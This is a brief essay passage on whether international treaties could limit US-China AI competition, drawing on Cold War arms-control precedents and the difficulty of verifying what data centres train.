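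Only a treaty directly addresses rivalry with other countries, but treaties have the least evidence from AI. The United States and China have agreed to share information about AI dangers and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. Such a limit could last, judging by the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which each lasted about three decades until the United States withdrew. But those treaties limited weapons that both sides could count from the outside. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly ran a large programme to make them. A data centre is easy to see, but inspectors would need access to know what it was training, so the Soviet case may be the closer precedent.
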